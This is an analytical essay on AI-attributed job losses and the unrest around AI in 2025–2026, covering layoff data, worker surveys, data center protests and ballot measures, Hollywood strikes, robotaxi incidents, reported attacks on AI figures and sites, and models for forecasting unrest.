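Layoffs are easier to notice than unfilled jobs, and employers increasingly attribute them to AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives the totals, and *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026) gives the number attributed to AI, which grew 160% in a year. Together they imply the following.

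| Announced US job cuts | January–November 2025 | January–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed to AI | about 55,000 | 142,393 |
| Attributed to anything else | about 1,116,000 | about 550,000 |
| Total | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
| AI's share | 5% | 21% |

Cuts attributed to AI more than doubled while cuts for all other reasons halved. The monthly numbers vary widely because a few large companies can dominate them. Employers attributed 1,265 cuts to AI in October and 20,992 in November. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) notes that consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI. These cuts are planned, and some will take years. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

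Employers who blame layoffs on AI may be making an excuse. Cameron (2026), in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*, quotes Kate Fortmueller, who studies labor in film and television, calling AI a "convenient boogey-man" for chief executives who want to raise shareholder value. Even a false explanation can create a grievance, because workers who hear that AI has replaced them may well believe it, and those who suspect an excuse have reason to be angry about being misled.

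In November 2026, economists at Goldman Sachs wrote that an "AI-driven layoff wave" had yet to arrive. They expected hiring and firing to stay low through 2027 and AI to displace more workers in later years. They warned that the full effect might not become apparent until a recession. In past recessions, employment in routine occupations dropped sharply and didn't recover.

### Actual and expected loss

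Few American workers say they have lost a job to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 workers, which the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned that summer. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 9% said they had received a promotion or other advancement because of it, and about 6% had found a kind of job that didn't exist before AI.

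The estimate is rough, because 3% of the sample is fewer than 40 people, and the question misses jobs that employers never advertised. But 3% of American workers would be close to 5 million people, while employers had attributed only 214,218 announced cuts to AI since Challenger began counting them in 2023. Many firms probably don't announce their cuts or don't mention AI, and some workers may blame AI wrongly. Employers' announcements are therefore a poor measure of how many people think they lost a job to AI.

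Many more people expect to lose a job to AI. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July. Google DeepMind, which partly employs Jacobs, supported the survey. Of the 7,106 respondents with jobs, 37% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years. The figure was 40% among white-collar workers and 29% among manual and service workers, which reverses the usual pattern of automation. Younger workers were more worried than older ones. The Indian respondents were mostly educated city dwellers, so the combined figures don't represent India as a whole.

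People can resent a loss they only expect, as French drivers did when they protested against a tax before anyone had paid it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the expectation of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology does. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. The argument is theoretical, and the comparison is only a loose one, since worrying about a layoff doesn't make it happen.

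Jacobs's results also show that not everyone who expects to be replaced is aggrieved. People who thought AI was more likely to replace their own job were on average less pessimistic about AI's effect on their country's politics. Many seemed to regard replacement as a change they could handle. Among those who expected to be replaced, 54% of people who valued their work mainly for the status it gave them thought AI would improve the availability of work in their industry, compared with 23% of those who worked mainly for pay.

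Pessimism about politics was instead associated with expecting AI to harm jobs across one's industry. In Britain, people who expected this were also more likely to think that the political and economic system was rigged. Workers who expect to be replaced in a thriving industry can look for another job in it. If they expect the whole industry to shrink, they have fewer alternatives, and their colleagues have the same problem. That would fit the evidence from the Swing riots, where machines caused less unrest near towns that offered other work.

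The survey can't show which belief came first. Generally gloomy people would give gloomy answers about both their industry and politics, and Jacobs accepts that similar answer scales probably explain part of the link. He also found no clear link between expecting to lose one's job and intending to vote for a right-wing or populist party. The earlier research on robots did find one, but it measured actual exposure, mostly among factory workers.

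Jobs provide more than pay. One-third of the workers whom Jacobs could classify valued their job mostly for its own sake, 23% for the company of other people and 17% for status, while 26% cared most about pay and benefits. These proportions hardly varied with income. So an employee who moves from one well-paid job to another because of AI might still feel a serious loss.

### Harm with no identifiable decision-maker

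Some terrorism researchers now ask whether AI could create conditions for political violence, as well as how terrorists might use it. One theory of such violence relies on two mechanisms, the *accountability gap* and the *tempo problem*. Both could also affect peaceful protest.

An accountability gap arises when people are harmed and nobody can identify who is responsible. Suppose a developer sells an AI customer-service system to thousands of companies. A manager at one of them buys it to shorten waiting times. A year later, the finance department notices that the call center needs fewer people and stops replacing those who leave. A young woman who would have got one of those jobs is now worse off, but none of these people decided to harm her. If she asks who is responsible, each can point to somebody else. According to the theory, her anger may then turn toward a visible person or institution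 that seems to represent the technology.

The claim that workers who lose out to AI have nobody obvious to blame is convincing for jobs that firms never fill. It is much less convincing for layoffs, because somebody at the company chose to dismiss those workers, and companies that attribute layoffs to AI do so publicly. The problem isn't new either, since many workers who lost out to robots also had nobody obvious to blame.

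If people harmed by automation can't find a culprit, they may decide they were unlucky, and then they have no grievance in the sense used here. Or they may blame a substitute, as many people did when they blamed trade and immigration for jobs lost to technology. People can blame someone for a decision without an accurate account of who made it. In Chile, a panel of experts and the government shared responsibility for the fare rise, but this hardly protected the government.

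Data centers could be a substitute target for anger at AI because they are large, they have addresses, and local officials vote on whether to allow them. Cameron cites J.P. Morgan's finding that 40 of 41 local ballot measures involving data centers in 2026 went against development. Ballot measures are a peaceful outlet, though, and the opposition may not be about jobs, since data centers also use a lot of electricity and water. To show that anger over jobs has moved to data centers, researchers would need to find that people who had lost work to AI, or expected to, opposed them more than otherwise similar neighbors did.

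### Change that outruns institutions

The tempo problem is that a company can introduce an AI system within months, while governments often take years to change labor law, retraining schemes or unemployment benefits. In the meantime, people who lose out look for help and don't find it. They may conclude, sometimes correctly, that institutions offer them no legitimate recourse, and a very small number may then turn to violence.

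So far, AI has spread much faster than its effects on employment have. The shortfall for young workers in exposed occupations grew by four percentage points in about a year, which is fast for a labor market but slow enough for a legislature to notice. American unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026. If speed creates the danger, as the theory holds, most of it is still ahead, and it would grow sharply if Goldman Sachs is right about what a recession might reveal.

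For young people, the more immediate problem may be that existing programs don't cover them. American unemployment insurance requires a record of earnings, so a graduate who has never been hired usually gets nothing. Running the program better or faster wouldn't help the group that AI seems to have affected most.

It is also unclear how many people think the legitimate routes are closed. Americans voted on data centers in 2026, and Chinese courts have awarded compensation to some workers whose employers replaced them with AI. The theory would be easier to test if surveys asked people who had lost work to AI whether they had sought help, from whom, and what happened. Tilly found that French cities had less collective violence during rapid growth, which is another reason to doubt that rapid change alone causes much unrest.

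### Grievance is common and violence is rare

The base-rate problem is the most serious objection to any account that traces AI violence to grievance. In the four countries that Jacobs surveyed, at least tens of millions of people must expect AI to take their job, and almost none of them will ever attack anyone. Even if a grievance over AI made a person ten times as likely to commit an attack, raising the chance from one in 100 million to one in 10 million, 9,999,999 of every 10 million aggrieved people would do nothing violent.

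Supporters of the theory concede that grievance is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of violence. They say that other processes, such as individual radicalization, explain why a few aggrieved people become violent. With this qualification, the theory no longer predicts mass violence, but it also does little to explain or predict who will be violent or when.

Even the weaker claim may be too strong if the grievance has to be about work. Someone who attacks an AI company because he thinks AI will kill everyone may not have lost a job or expect to lose one. The theory avoids this problem by counting fear of catastrophe as a grievance, but the broader the definition, the less useful it is for understanding the effects of automation.

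The base-rate problem is less serious for explanations of peaceful protest. Millions of people sign petitions and join marches, so researchers can check whether those with worsening prospects do so more often. Kurer and colleagues made this comparison and found a small but measurable effect. A handful of attackers is too few for such a comparison.

### Are educated workers more likely to protest?

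Educated workers would probably protest more readily over AI than other workers. They tend to have more of the resources that make protest easier, and white-collar workers were the most likely to expect to be replaced. A graduate who can't start the career she trained for also faces the kind of worsening prospects that mobilized people in the European survey data.

The people with the most resources for organizing have mostly not lost out. Experienced workers have colleagues, professional associations and sometimes unions, and the payroll data show no comparable gap for them. The young people who weren't hired have no workplace to organize in, can't go on strike, and don't know who their colleagues would have been. They do have universities, old classmates and often free time, which were enough for Chilean students to organize protests in 2019.

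Education may also affect how people protest. In Jacobs's survey, graduates had about 40% lower odds of supporting a right-wing or populist party than non-graduates, after controlling for income, age and other characteristics. British graduates were also less willing to see existing institutions dismantled. These are opinions about politics in general, and a few years of failed job applications might change them. For now, graduates angry about AI seem more likely to join a campaign, a union drive or a march than a riot.

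### Is there a shared moment of loss?

Unrest can cascade only if people see others joining, but the losses from AI have so far been spread thinly across separate layoffs and jobs that firms never fill. A firm that stops hiring beginners makes no announcement, and the applicants it would have chosen never learn that they lost anything. Thousands of people can each send out 200 applications and conclude that their own résumé is the problem.

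*AI Job Losses in China* (IANS, 2026) summarizes a Guardian report that driverless cabs put taxi drivers out of work in Wuhan, in central China. The drivers were able to return to work when the fleet was withdrawn for an investigation, which happened because some of the cabs stalled and blocked traffic, not because of a protest. Unlike a rejected applicant, the drivers lost fares at the same time and in the same streets as others in their position, they could watch the cars that were taking their passengers, and anyone could tell which fleet was responsible. Indonesia's delivery riders had similar advantages when they assembled within a day of Affan Kurniawan's death.

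White-collar losses in China are as scattered as those elsewhere. Tian Zemin, a cinematographer with almost 20 years in Beijing's film industry, wrote online that he had been "replaced by a piece of software." His grievance is clear, but he named no employer and gave other people nothing to join.

Chinese workers also have less to fall back on than the American figures suggest US workers have. According to a think tank cited by the Guardian, 320 million Chinese, about 44% of the workforce, would be in flexible employment in 2026, up from 160 million in 2019. Many turned to driving for ride-hailing apps when industries such as property and private education shrank, so robotaxis threaten work that people took up after losing better jobs. The Chinese government has more power than the American one to limit the damage, for example by telling companies how many people to hire, but having that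 power might also make the government easier to blame. Because open criticism is risky in China, a lack of visible protest is weak evidence that people are content.

In the United States, graduation may be the closest thing to a shared moment. Each June, hundreds of thousands of people with similar expectations start looking for work at the same time, while still in touch with their classmates. If AI sharply reduced hiring in a single year, that year's graduates would discover it within weeks of one another. Fairlie and Wu thought such an effect might first be large enough to detect in the summer of 2026, but unemployment did not jump that summer.

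A recession could put far more people out of work at the same time by turning years of gradual displacement into a few months of layoffs. It would also make blame harder to assign, since employers could point to falling sales and workers couldn't easily tell which jobs AI would have taken anyway. They might find out only in the recovery, if employers didn't rehire as sales returned.

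## What unrest over AI has there been so far?

The losses from AI have been scattered, and by late 2026 few workers had protested them. Most protests over AI were about data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. These protests were mostly small and peaceful, and the main complaints were about electricity, water, land and who gets to decide what a town allows. Workers in a few industries with strong unions went on strike over AI. A very small number of people turned to violence, but as far as is publicly known, none did so over a lost job.

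### Data centers in the United States

ACLED's *United States and Canada Overview* (2026) counted close to 75 demonstrations against data centers in the United States from January to April 2026. More than 40% of them took place in April, which makes at least 30 that month, up from about 15 a month from January to March. There were about as many demonstrations against President Trump in April, but it was a quiet month. Americans held 789 demonstrations of all kinds, 76% fewer than in March, and about 4% of them were against data centers.

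Residents also objected through petitions, lawsuits and planning meetings, which protest counts leave out. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, tracks data center developments that local opposition has blocked or delayed. The table combines the project's figures from its own *Q1 2026* (2026), Fortune (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

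| | End of 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition groups | 396 | 833 | 843 |
| Projects blocked or delayed in the quarter | – | at least 75 | 45 |
| Value of those projects | – | about $130 billion | $68 billion |

The first quarter of 2026 roughly matched the whole of 2025. The second quarter was lower, but the 45 projects still made up more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in that period. The dollar figures need some care because they include the full value of projects that opponents only delayed. It can also be hard to tell why a project failed. The developer of one 250-megawatt facility blamed zoning changes when it dropped its plans, but residents had been protesting and petitioning for some time and may have prompted those changes.

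Humans First, a conservative group, made the first attempt at a national protest on July 18, 2026. Its co-founder Amy Kremer had been a leader of the Tea Party, the right-wing populist movement of 2009. Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026) reported a month beforehand that the group had planned rallies in at least 13 locations. Reuters' *Data center opponents stage 142 protests across 42 US states* (2026) reported 142 protests in 42 states on the day, including 18 in Texas, the most of any state.

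Many of these rallies were tiny. About a dozen people came to each of the rallies in Atlanta and Tyler, Texas, and around 50 came to one in California's Imperial County. Local organizers told Reuters that attendance was lower than expected in some rural areas and big cities. CoStar, a property news service, put the national total in the thousands. An average of 50 people per rally would give about 7,000. By comparison, roughly 300,000 people joined the first day of the yellow vest protests in France, which has about a fifth of the US population.

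Better figures may never exist. The Crowd Counting Consortium's *US Protest Events*, a database from Harvard and the University of Connecticut, has a crowd size for only about 30% of its events. Larger gatherings are much more likely to have a recorded size, so an average of those sizes would overstate how big a typical rally was.

The organizers' demands on July 18 included openness about planned developments, protection of water and other resources, and a way to hold developers to their promises. They also wanted benefits for the host communities, such as well-paid union jobs. Reuters mentions no demand about workers AI might replace. Kremer and some other organizers didn't want a moratorium on new data centers, although New York had already adopted one.

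People on the left also came to a data center protest that a pro-Trump activist had called in Kenilworth, New Jersey. The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But* describes a few dozen people chanting "We want water, not AI!" in heavy rain outside the borough hall. A *New York Post* writer who was there thought they looked like "mostly lefties."

### The European protests

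Stop Dirty Data Centres, a coalition of European climate and local democracy groups, organized protests on November 6 and 7, 2026, to demand a moratorium on large data centers across Europe. About 2,000 people marched in Dublin and 1,300 gathered in Helsinki, according to Bloomberg's *AI Backlash Spreads Across Europe With Data Center Protests* (2026). Both crowds were far larger than those at the American rallies in July whose sizes are known.

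The most confrontational protest was in Amsterdam, where more than 100 people broke into the construction site of a data center that Microsoft plans to use. Gil (2026), in *More Than 100 Protesters Storm a Microsoft Data Center Site in Amsterdam*, reports that the mayor had banned the protest, riot police intervened, and police arrested at least one person. A campaigner estimated that 400 people took part in all. The Dutch group Geef Tegengas had already occupied the site once since June.

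Geef Tegengas said that the data center would use as much electricity as every household in Amsterdam and slow the construction of 30,000 homes. It also accused Microsoft of facilitating genocide and objected to "AI slop," meaning low-quality material that AI produces in bulk. The coalition's concerns include energy bills, water, the climate, AI in warfare and the power of big technology companies over democracy. Gil does not list jobs among the concerns. Some of these protesters would presumably oppose Microsoft whatever it was building, so counting all of them as protesting about AI would be a mistake.

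### Data centers at the ballot box

In the United States, people expressed much of their anger over data centers through voting rather than unrest. Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development* that on November 3, 2026, voters favored restriction in 40 of 41 local contests on measures affecting data centers. They approved 27 measures against data centers, including five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and defeated 13 measures in favor of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Voters had also favored limits in each of six local votes earlier in the year.

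The result is very lopsided, but the 41 contests weren't a random sample of American towns. Most places have never voted on a data center, and those that did probably had a controversial project or an active opposition group. Ohio alone had 21 of the measures, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Nine of the 40 were also non-binding. Still, polls point the same way. In an October survey by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers, and in a national Reuters/Ipsos poll in June, only 14% of respondents said they would support an AI data center in their own community.

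The effect on elections for office is harder to judge. In Festus, Missouri, a town of 12,000, voters removed all four incumbent council members on the ballot after the city approved a data center. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his Republican opponent "the face of data centers." *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) cites a *Newsweek* analysis which found that the lawmakers who had most strongly supported faster data center development were the most likely to lose. But Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the same election, so if the strongest supporters were mostly Republicans, many would have lost anyway.

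Officials had begun to respond before the election. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes state and local governments adopting restrictions before any developer had proposed a project. In Maine, a bill for a statewide moratorium failed only because the governor vetoed it. Cameron quotes a J.P. Morgan strategist who wrote that the AI buildout "was on the ballot this year, and it lost." But the strategist added that earlier efforts to slow it had been temporary or had struggled to advance.

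### Strikes over AI

The best-known strikes over AI took place in Hollywood. In 2023, about 11,500 American screenwriters stopped work for 148 days. Pay was the largest issue, but they also demanded limits on AI and won a rule that studios can't require writers to use it. Film and television actors struck for 118 days that year and won the right to consent to and be paid for digital copies of themselves. Video game performers went on strike in July 2024, with AI as the main sticking point, and reached a deal the following summer.

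Few of the strikers had lost work to AI. They were protecting their jobs from a threat they foresaw, which fits the survey evidence on worsening prospects. They also had strong unions and employers who could meet their demands.

These strikes followed the expiry of union contracts rather than a small triggering event. The writers walked out the day after their contract expired, and the actors soon after theirs did. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts also struck as soon as their contract ran out in 2024, seeking higher pay and protection from automated port machinery. A contract's expiry date, rather like the Monday prayers in Leipzig, lets everyone know in advance when to act. Most office workers in the occupations that AI threatens have no union contract, so they have no such date.

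Demonstrations about AI and jobs outside union disputes have been rarer. TechSpot covered one in Poland that used robots as protesters to warn that AI and automation could take human jobs. It sounds more like a publicity stunt than the start of a labor movement.

### Robotaxis

*AI Job Losses in China* mentions no street protest by taxi drivers in Wuhan, though a taxi company there had asked the authorities to restrict robotaxis as early as 2024. Robotaxis should still be a likelier cause of unrest than office software, because the loss of work is so visible. The fleet's withdrawal after some cabs stalled gave the drivers relief but didn't settle whether robotaxis should replace them, so the same conflict could resume when the fleet returns.

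In California, much of the anger has followed accidents. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another vehicle hit her. The state suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later. In October 2025 a car run by Waymo, Google's sister company, killed KitKat, a cat that lived at a corner shop in the city's Mission District. Neighbors built a shrine, and a city supervisor called for letting voters in each county ban driverless cars.

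Like past triggers, KitKat's death was sudden and quickly became well known, and people could blame a named company for it. Some residents also saw it as proof that technology firms were using their streets as a laboratory. Yet it led to mourning and a political proposal rather than a wave of protest, perhaps because few people were already close to protesting about robotaxis.

Crowds have destroyed Waymo cars, but in the worst cases they had gathered for other reasons. In February 2024, a crowd celebrating the Lunar New Year in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed a Waymo and set it on fire. In June 2025, people burned several in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. Some of those involved may have hated robotaxis, but an empty car in the middle of a crowd is also easy to attack. Neither incident is good evidence of anger over lost driving jobs.

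Drivers' unions have mostly taken their concerns about jobs to lawmakers. The Teamsters, who represent many American truck drivers, backed California bills that would have required a trained human in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. The dispute over jobs has been slow and organized, unlike the bursts of anger about safety that the accidents caused.

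### Attacks on people and buildings

Early on April 10, 2026, somebody threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set a gate on fire but hurt nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterward. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) report in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* that, according to court papers, he was carrying a document about AI's purported risk to humanity and "our impending extinction." The alleged motive was therefore fear of human extinction rather than unemployment.

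On April 13, federal prosecutors charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm and destroying property with explosives. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* reports that San Francisco's district attorney also announced state charges, including attempted murder. No court had ruled on these allegations at that point. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, said the man had no role in the group but had posted about 34 messages on its online forum, none of which explicitly called for violence.

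Four days before that attack, somebody fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councilor in Indianapolis, and left a note reading "No Data Centers." Gibson was at home but wasn't hurt. He had recently backed a data center in his district that some residents opposed. By mid-April the police hadn't announced a suspect or a motive, and ACLED's overview for May still described the attacker as unidentified. The note suggests that the attack was about data centers, but it doesn't show whether the attacker objected to the electricity bills, the noise or AI itself.

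In September 2026, vandals in Montreal smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at Mila, a leading AI research institute, and damaged the nearby building of an AI company. Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, reports that police suspected a group of about ten and questioned a 25-year-old woman found near the scene, then released her without conditions. Wilkins connects the vandalism to anxiety about an AI doomsday, but this is a guess, since the one slogan he quotes was a call to burn data centers, with no reason given.

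These incidents are serious but too few to reveal a trend. The Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton-based group that tracks political violence, had cataloged at least six cases of threats or harassment against local officials over AI or data centers in the year to April 2026. Attacks on American public figures have also become more common for reasons unrelated to AI. ACLED attributes them mainly to individuals acting alone with easy access to guns, and notes that a polarized climate lowers the threshold for violence. Almost any bitter dispute may then attract an attacker, so the shooting in Indianapolis may reflect American politics as much as the dispute over data centers.

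### The French student protests of autumn 2026

The claim that the French student protests of autumn 2026 were partly about AI is plausible but unproven. French employers had been giving fewer permanent jobs to young people in occupations exposed to AI. This may have given students a grievance, but it doesn't show why they protested. Students in France have often protested over university admissions, budgets and labor law, and someone looking for AI unrest could read AI into almost any complaint about the future.

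Better evidence would be a demand about AI in the student unions' published lists, or a survey in which protesters named it without prompting. Higher turnout among students heading for occupations exposed to AI, such as programming or translation, would also help. A few placards about AI would show only that some students care about it. Without stronger evidence than that, the protests don't belong in a count of unrest over AI.

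### Did any small event set off a wave?

As of late 2026, no single event had set off protests over AI the way the fare rise did in Santiago. The data center movement grew through hundreds of local disputes, and organizers scheduled its largest coordinated days in advance. ACLED described the American demonstrations as driven by grassroots concerns and expected them to increase before the midterm elections, a pattern typical of ordinary political campaigns.

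The number of opposition groups more than doubled in the first three months of 2026, which is the closest thing to a sudden change so far. Some of that increase may be groups that already existed but that Data Center Watch hadn't found before. Even if the increase was real, it doesn't look like a cascade from a single event, because the groups formed in 49 states around separate projects. Data Center Watch attributes the surge partly to communities having learned an "opposition playbook." The Swing riots spread in a similar way, but these groups mostly spread petitions and zoning challenges.

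Local protests often did have a trigger. A company proposed a data center or a council approved one, and residents who had never thought about the subject started to organize. Kremer said that people "just woke up one day" and found out what was coming to their community. But each trigger affected one town, and the protest usually stayed there. The threshold model would treat these protests as many separate small crowds, so a cascade in one has little effect on the others.

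The crowds had a chance to join up on July 18, but they mostly didn't. People in nearly every state were willing to protest first, but in places like Atlanta and Tyler hardly anyone joined them. Opposition was widespread, with only a third of Americans approving of the pace of construction. Perhaps most opponents saw no need to rally in the heat when they could sign a petition or vote in November. They may also have felt, like the students in Hong Kong, that they could leave the rally to others.

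The attack on Altman's home could also have set off something larger. Prosecutors allege that the suspect wrote of leading others by example, but no wave of similar attacks is known to have followed, and groups that warn about AI's dangers condemned the attack. Arrests could have had the same effect, since the state's response brought out the largest crowds in Chile and Indonesia. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports at least 37 arrests at American data center protests by August 2026, mostly of peaceful people who had broken minor rules. Police arrested an Indiana maintenance manager after he refused to identify himself, which he called "a flex of power." The arrests angered people locally but don't seem to have brought out large crowds.

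The events of 2025 and 2026 give little support to the idea that a small trigger sets off AI unrest. They don't refute it either, because the model concerns discontent that people haven't yet acted on in public, and opponents of data centers have been acting on theirs for some time. Discontent about jobs fits the model better, because so few people have protested about it.

### Why do data centers draw protest when layoffs don't?

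The most important difference is probably that residents can still stop a data center when they learn about it. A developer usually needs permission, which requires a scheduled public meeting and a vote by officials who later stand for reelection. By the time workers hear of a layoff, the company has generally decided. American law requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of many mass layoffs, but nobody outside the company votes on them.

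Opponents of data centers have also often won, which gives residents of other towns reason to think that a few evenings at council meetings may be worthwhile. Laid-off office workers have few such victories to copy. The clearest examples are the Hollywood strikes, which depended on unions that most workers don't have.

Neighbors are also easier to organize than former colleagues. They stay in the same place, already know one another, and face the same power bills whatever their politics. Dismissed workers scatter and have to spend time looking for new jobs, for which they may need a reference from the employer they would be protesting against. The accountability gap makes organizing even harder for people a firm never hired.

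Local harm can't fully explain the opposition to data centers, however. In a survey reported by Fortune (2026), only 8% of Americans who oppose data centers live near one. That is hard to reconcile with a Pew Research Center estimate, cited by ACLED, that 42% of Americans live within five miles of an operating or planned data center. The two probably define "near" differently, and many people may not know what is planned nearby. But even if 8% is much too low, many opponents must be objecting to something other than the effects on their own view, noise or water supply. A petition against one proposed project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures, surely far more than the number of people who live near the site.

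These opponents may be objecting to more than the data centers themselves. Cameron describes the issue as a proxy for worries about the cost of living. Eva Cardona, who organized the rally in Tyler and had never been an activist before, told Reuters that she was alarmed by "unregulated AI." In Amsterdam the complaints ranged from housing to war. People with such different concerns can gather at a building site without having to agree, much as drivers with different politics gathered at the French roundabouts.

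Fear for jobs may be part of this mixture. In an October survey by the financial company TIAA, which Cameron also cites, 40% of respondents considered AI in the workplace a threat to their retirement plans. But the known demands of the July and November protests were not about jobs. People may be leaving jobs out because a town council can refuse a building permit but can't protect anyone's career. If so, counts of protests by topic would understate anger about work. An accountant who fears being replaced and attends a rally about water use would be counted only as an opponent of data centers.

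## Could indicators give early warning?

Governments, unions and employers have a reason to look for earlier signs of anger about work if protest counts understate it. Researchers have tried for decades to forecast unrest from political, economic and media data. They have had some success identifying countries at higher risk, but much less predicting when unrest will start. Nobody can yet test a forecast of mass unrest over AI, because no large wave of it has occurred.

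### Why the date may be unknowable

Kuran argued that revolutions will keep taking the world by surprise because people hide the preferences that determine when a cascade can start. East Germany is his strongest case, since its secret police, the Stasi, watched the population more closely than almost any other agency. *Daniel Drezner, on the fall of the Berlin Wall* (freekorea.us, 2014) quotes an article by Drezner, a political scientist, according to which the Stasi estimated that Leipzig had only a few hundred activists in the fall of 1989. That estimate may well have been right, but more than 300,000 people were marching there by November, and a count of activists would have left out nearly all of them.

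A survey of thresholds would have the same problem. In the earlier bell-curve example, fewer than 3% of people protest when the average threshold is 22%, and practically everyone does when it is 21%. A random sample of 1,000 people could estimate that average to within about 0.6 points. The main obstacle is inaccurate answers, because most people have never had to decide how many others must march before they would join. If respondents overstated their thresholds by an average of one point, the survey would miss the danger.

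Kuran's argument is about the timing of unrest. An analyst who knows that people in a country are afraid to speak and that their lives are getting worse can still reasonably call the country high-risk without predicting when unrest will start. The argument may also be too pessimistic about predicting unrest in large democracies, where people can complain openly.

After an event, people tend to exaggerate how predictable it was. *Now out of Never* cites the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's experiments on this. A fair test of a forecasting method must therefore use only what an analyst could have known beforehand.

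### Forecasting civil war and collapse

*A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates, Gurr and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known attempt at early warning. The CIA funded the task force behind it. The model was meant to forecast civil wars, genocides, and sudden collapses of democracy or central authority two years ahead.

These events began in only about 1.9% of country-years between 1955 and 2003. The researchers therefore borrowed a method that doctors use to study rare diseases. They took 117 cases in which instability began, looked at each country two years earlier, and compared it with three stable countries from the same region and year. After testing many variables they kept four:

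- the type of regime, in five categories from full autocracy to full democracy
- infant mortality, relative to the world average
- whether at least four neighboring countries had major armed conflicts
- whether the state severely discriminated against a minority

The model correctly classified about 82% of both the unstable and the stable cases. Regime type mattered most. The odds of instability were about 37 times as high in partial democracies with bitterly polarized, winner-take-all politics as in full autocracies. Inequality, inflation, recession and public debt were not statistically significant when added to the model.

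They then tested how well an analyst could have forecast each year from 1995 to 2004 using only the data available beforehand. Of the 21 onsets in that decade, 18 occurred in countries that the model had placed in the riskiest fifth. But that fifth also included 233 country-years without an onset. A country in that group therefore had about a 7% chance of an onset in a given year, compared with 1.7% for all countries and 0.3% for the rest. The ranking is useful, but if each placement in the riskiest fifth counted as a warning, about 13 of every 14 warnings were false.

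The model's accuracy depended surprisingly little on lead time. It was slightly more accurate one year ahead than two, and still about 75% accurate four years ahead. Regime type and infant mortality usually change slowly, so the model can put a country in the high-risk group for years before anything happens there. It seems much better at identifying which countries are at risk than at predicting when trouble will start.

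The model's accuracy also didn't last. In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) tested it on other periods and found that its predictive power had peaked in 1995–2004, the decade Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test. It did relatively poorly in later years, only partly because of the Arab uprisings of 2011. Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the causes of instability change over time. This is a serious problem for forecasting unrest over AI, since models are trained on past data, and none of that data comes from an economy in which software does much of the office work.

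The definitions of onset also fit sudden unrest poorly. They would exclude Chile's 2019 uprising and the yellow vest protests, neither of which killed 1,000 people or brought down the political system.

### Forecasting protest

Peaceful uprisings have been harder to forecast. Chenoweth and Ulfelder (2015), in *Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?*, built separate models from four explanations: grievance, modernization, resource mobilization and political opportunity. They measured accuracy partly by the chance that a model assigned a higher risk to a randomly chosen case with an uprising than to one without. The political opportunity model was the most accurate, while the grievance and resource mobilization models had some predictive power.

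Chenoweth and Ulfelder then combined the strongest variables from all four models to forecast major nonviolent uprisings in 2011 and 2012. The results were mixed and suggested that people's choices may matter more than slow-changing conditions. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari (2022) wrote that researchers had yet to find a highly accurate model for mostly unarmed uprisings. They thought this might be partly because the field relies on methods that assume in advance the shape of the relationship between predictors and uprisings.

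Forecasters also need a consistent record of when unrest happened. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has one that covers 130 countries, which Barrett, Appendino and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring Social Unrest Using Media Reports*. They counted articles in major American, British and Canadian news outlets that mention a country together with words such as "protest," "riot" or "revolution." They excluded articles containing words such as "Protestant," "anniversary" and "movie." For each month,

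- index = (unrest articles about the country ÷ average monthly number of all articles over the previous year) × a constant that sets the country's long-run average to 100

Dividing instead by the number of articles about that country alone made later protests in Egypt in 2011 almost invisible, because journalists write more about a country in general after unrest begins there.

The index is available within days, and its spikes closely match independent timelines of major unrest. But the typical country has only about three articles a month about unrest, so a few editors' decisions can change its score. Barrett (2024), in *Reported Social Unrest Index*, warns against comparing levels between countries, since foreign journalists cover some more closely than others. The IMF's *Reported Social Unrest Index (RSUI)* page adds that some outlets confuse China with Hong Kong.

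A spike also measures unrest that has already started, and it is a weak guide to what comes next. Barrett and colleagues found that major unrest was associated with a three-percentage-point rise in the chance of more unrest in the same country over the next six months, and a one-point rise in neighboring countries. But recent unrest predicted future unrest no better than the country's average rate did.

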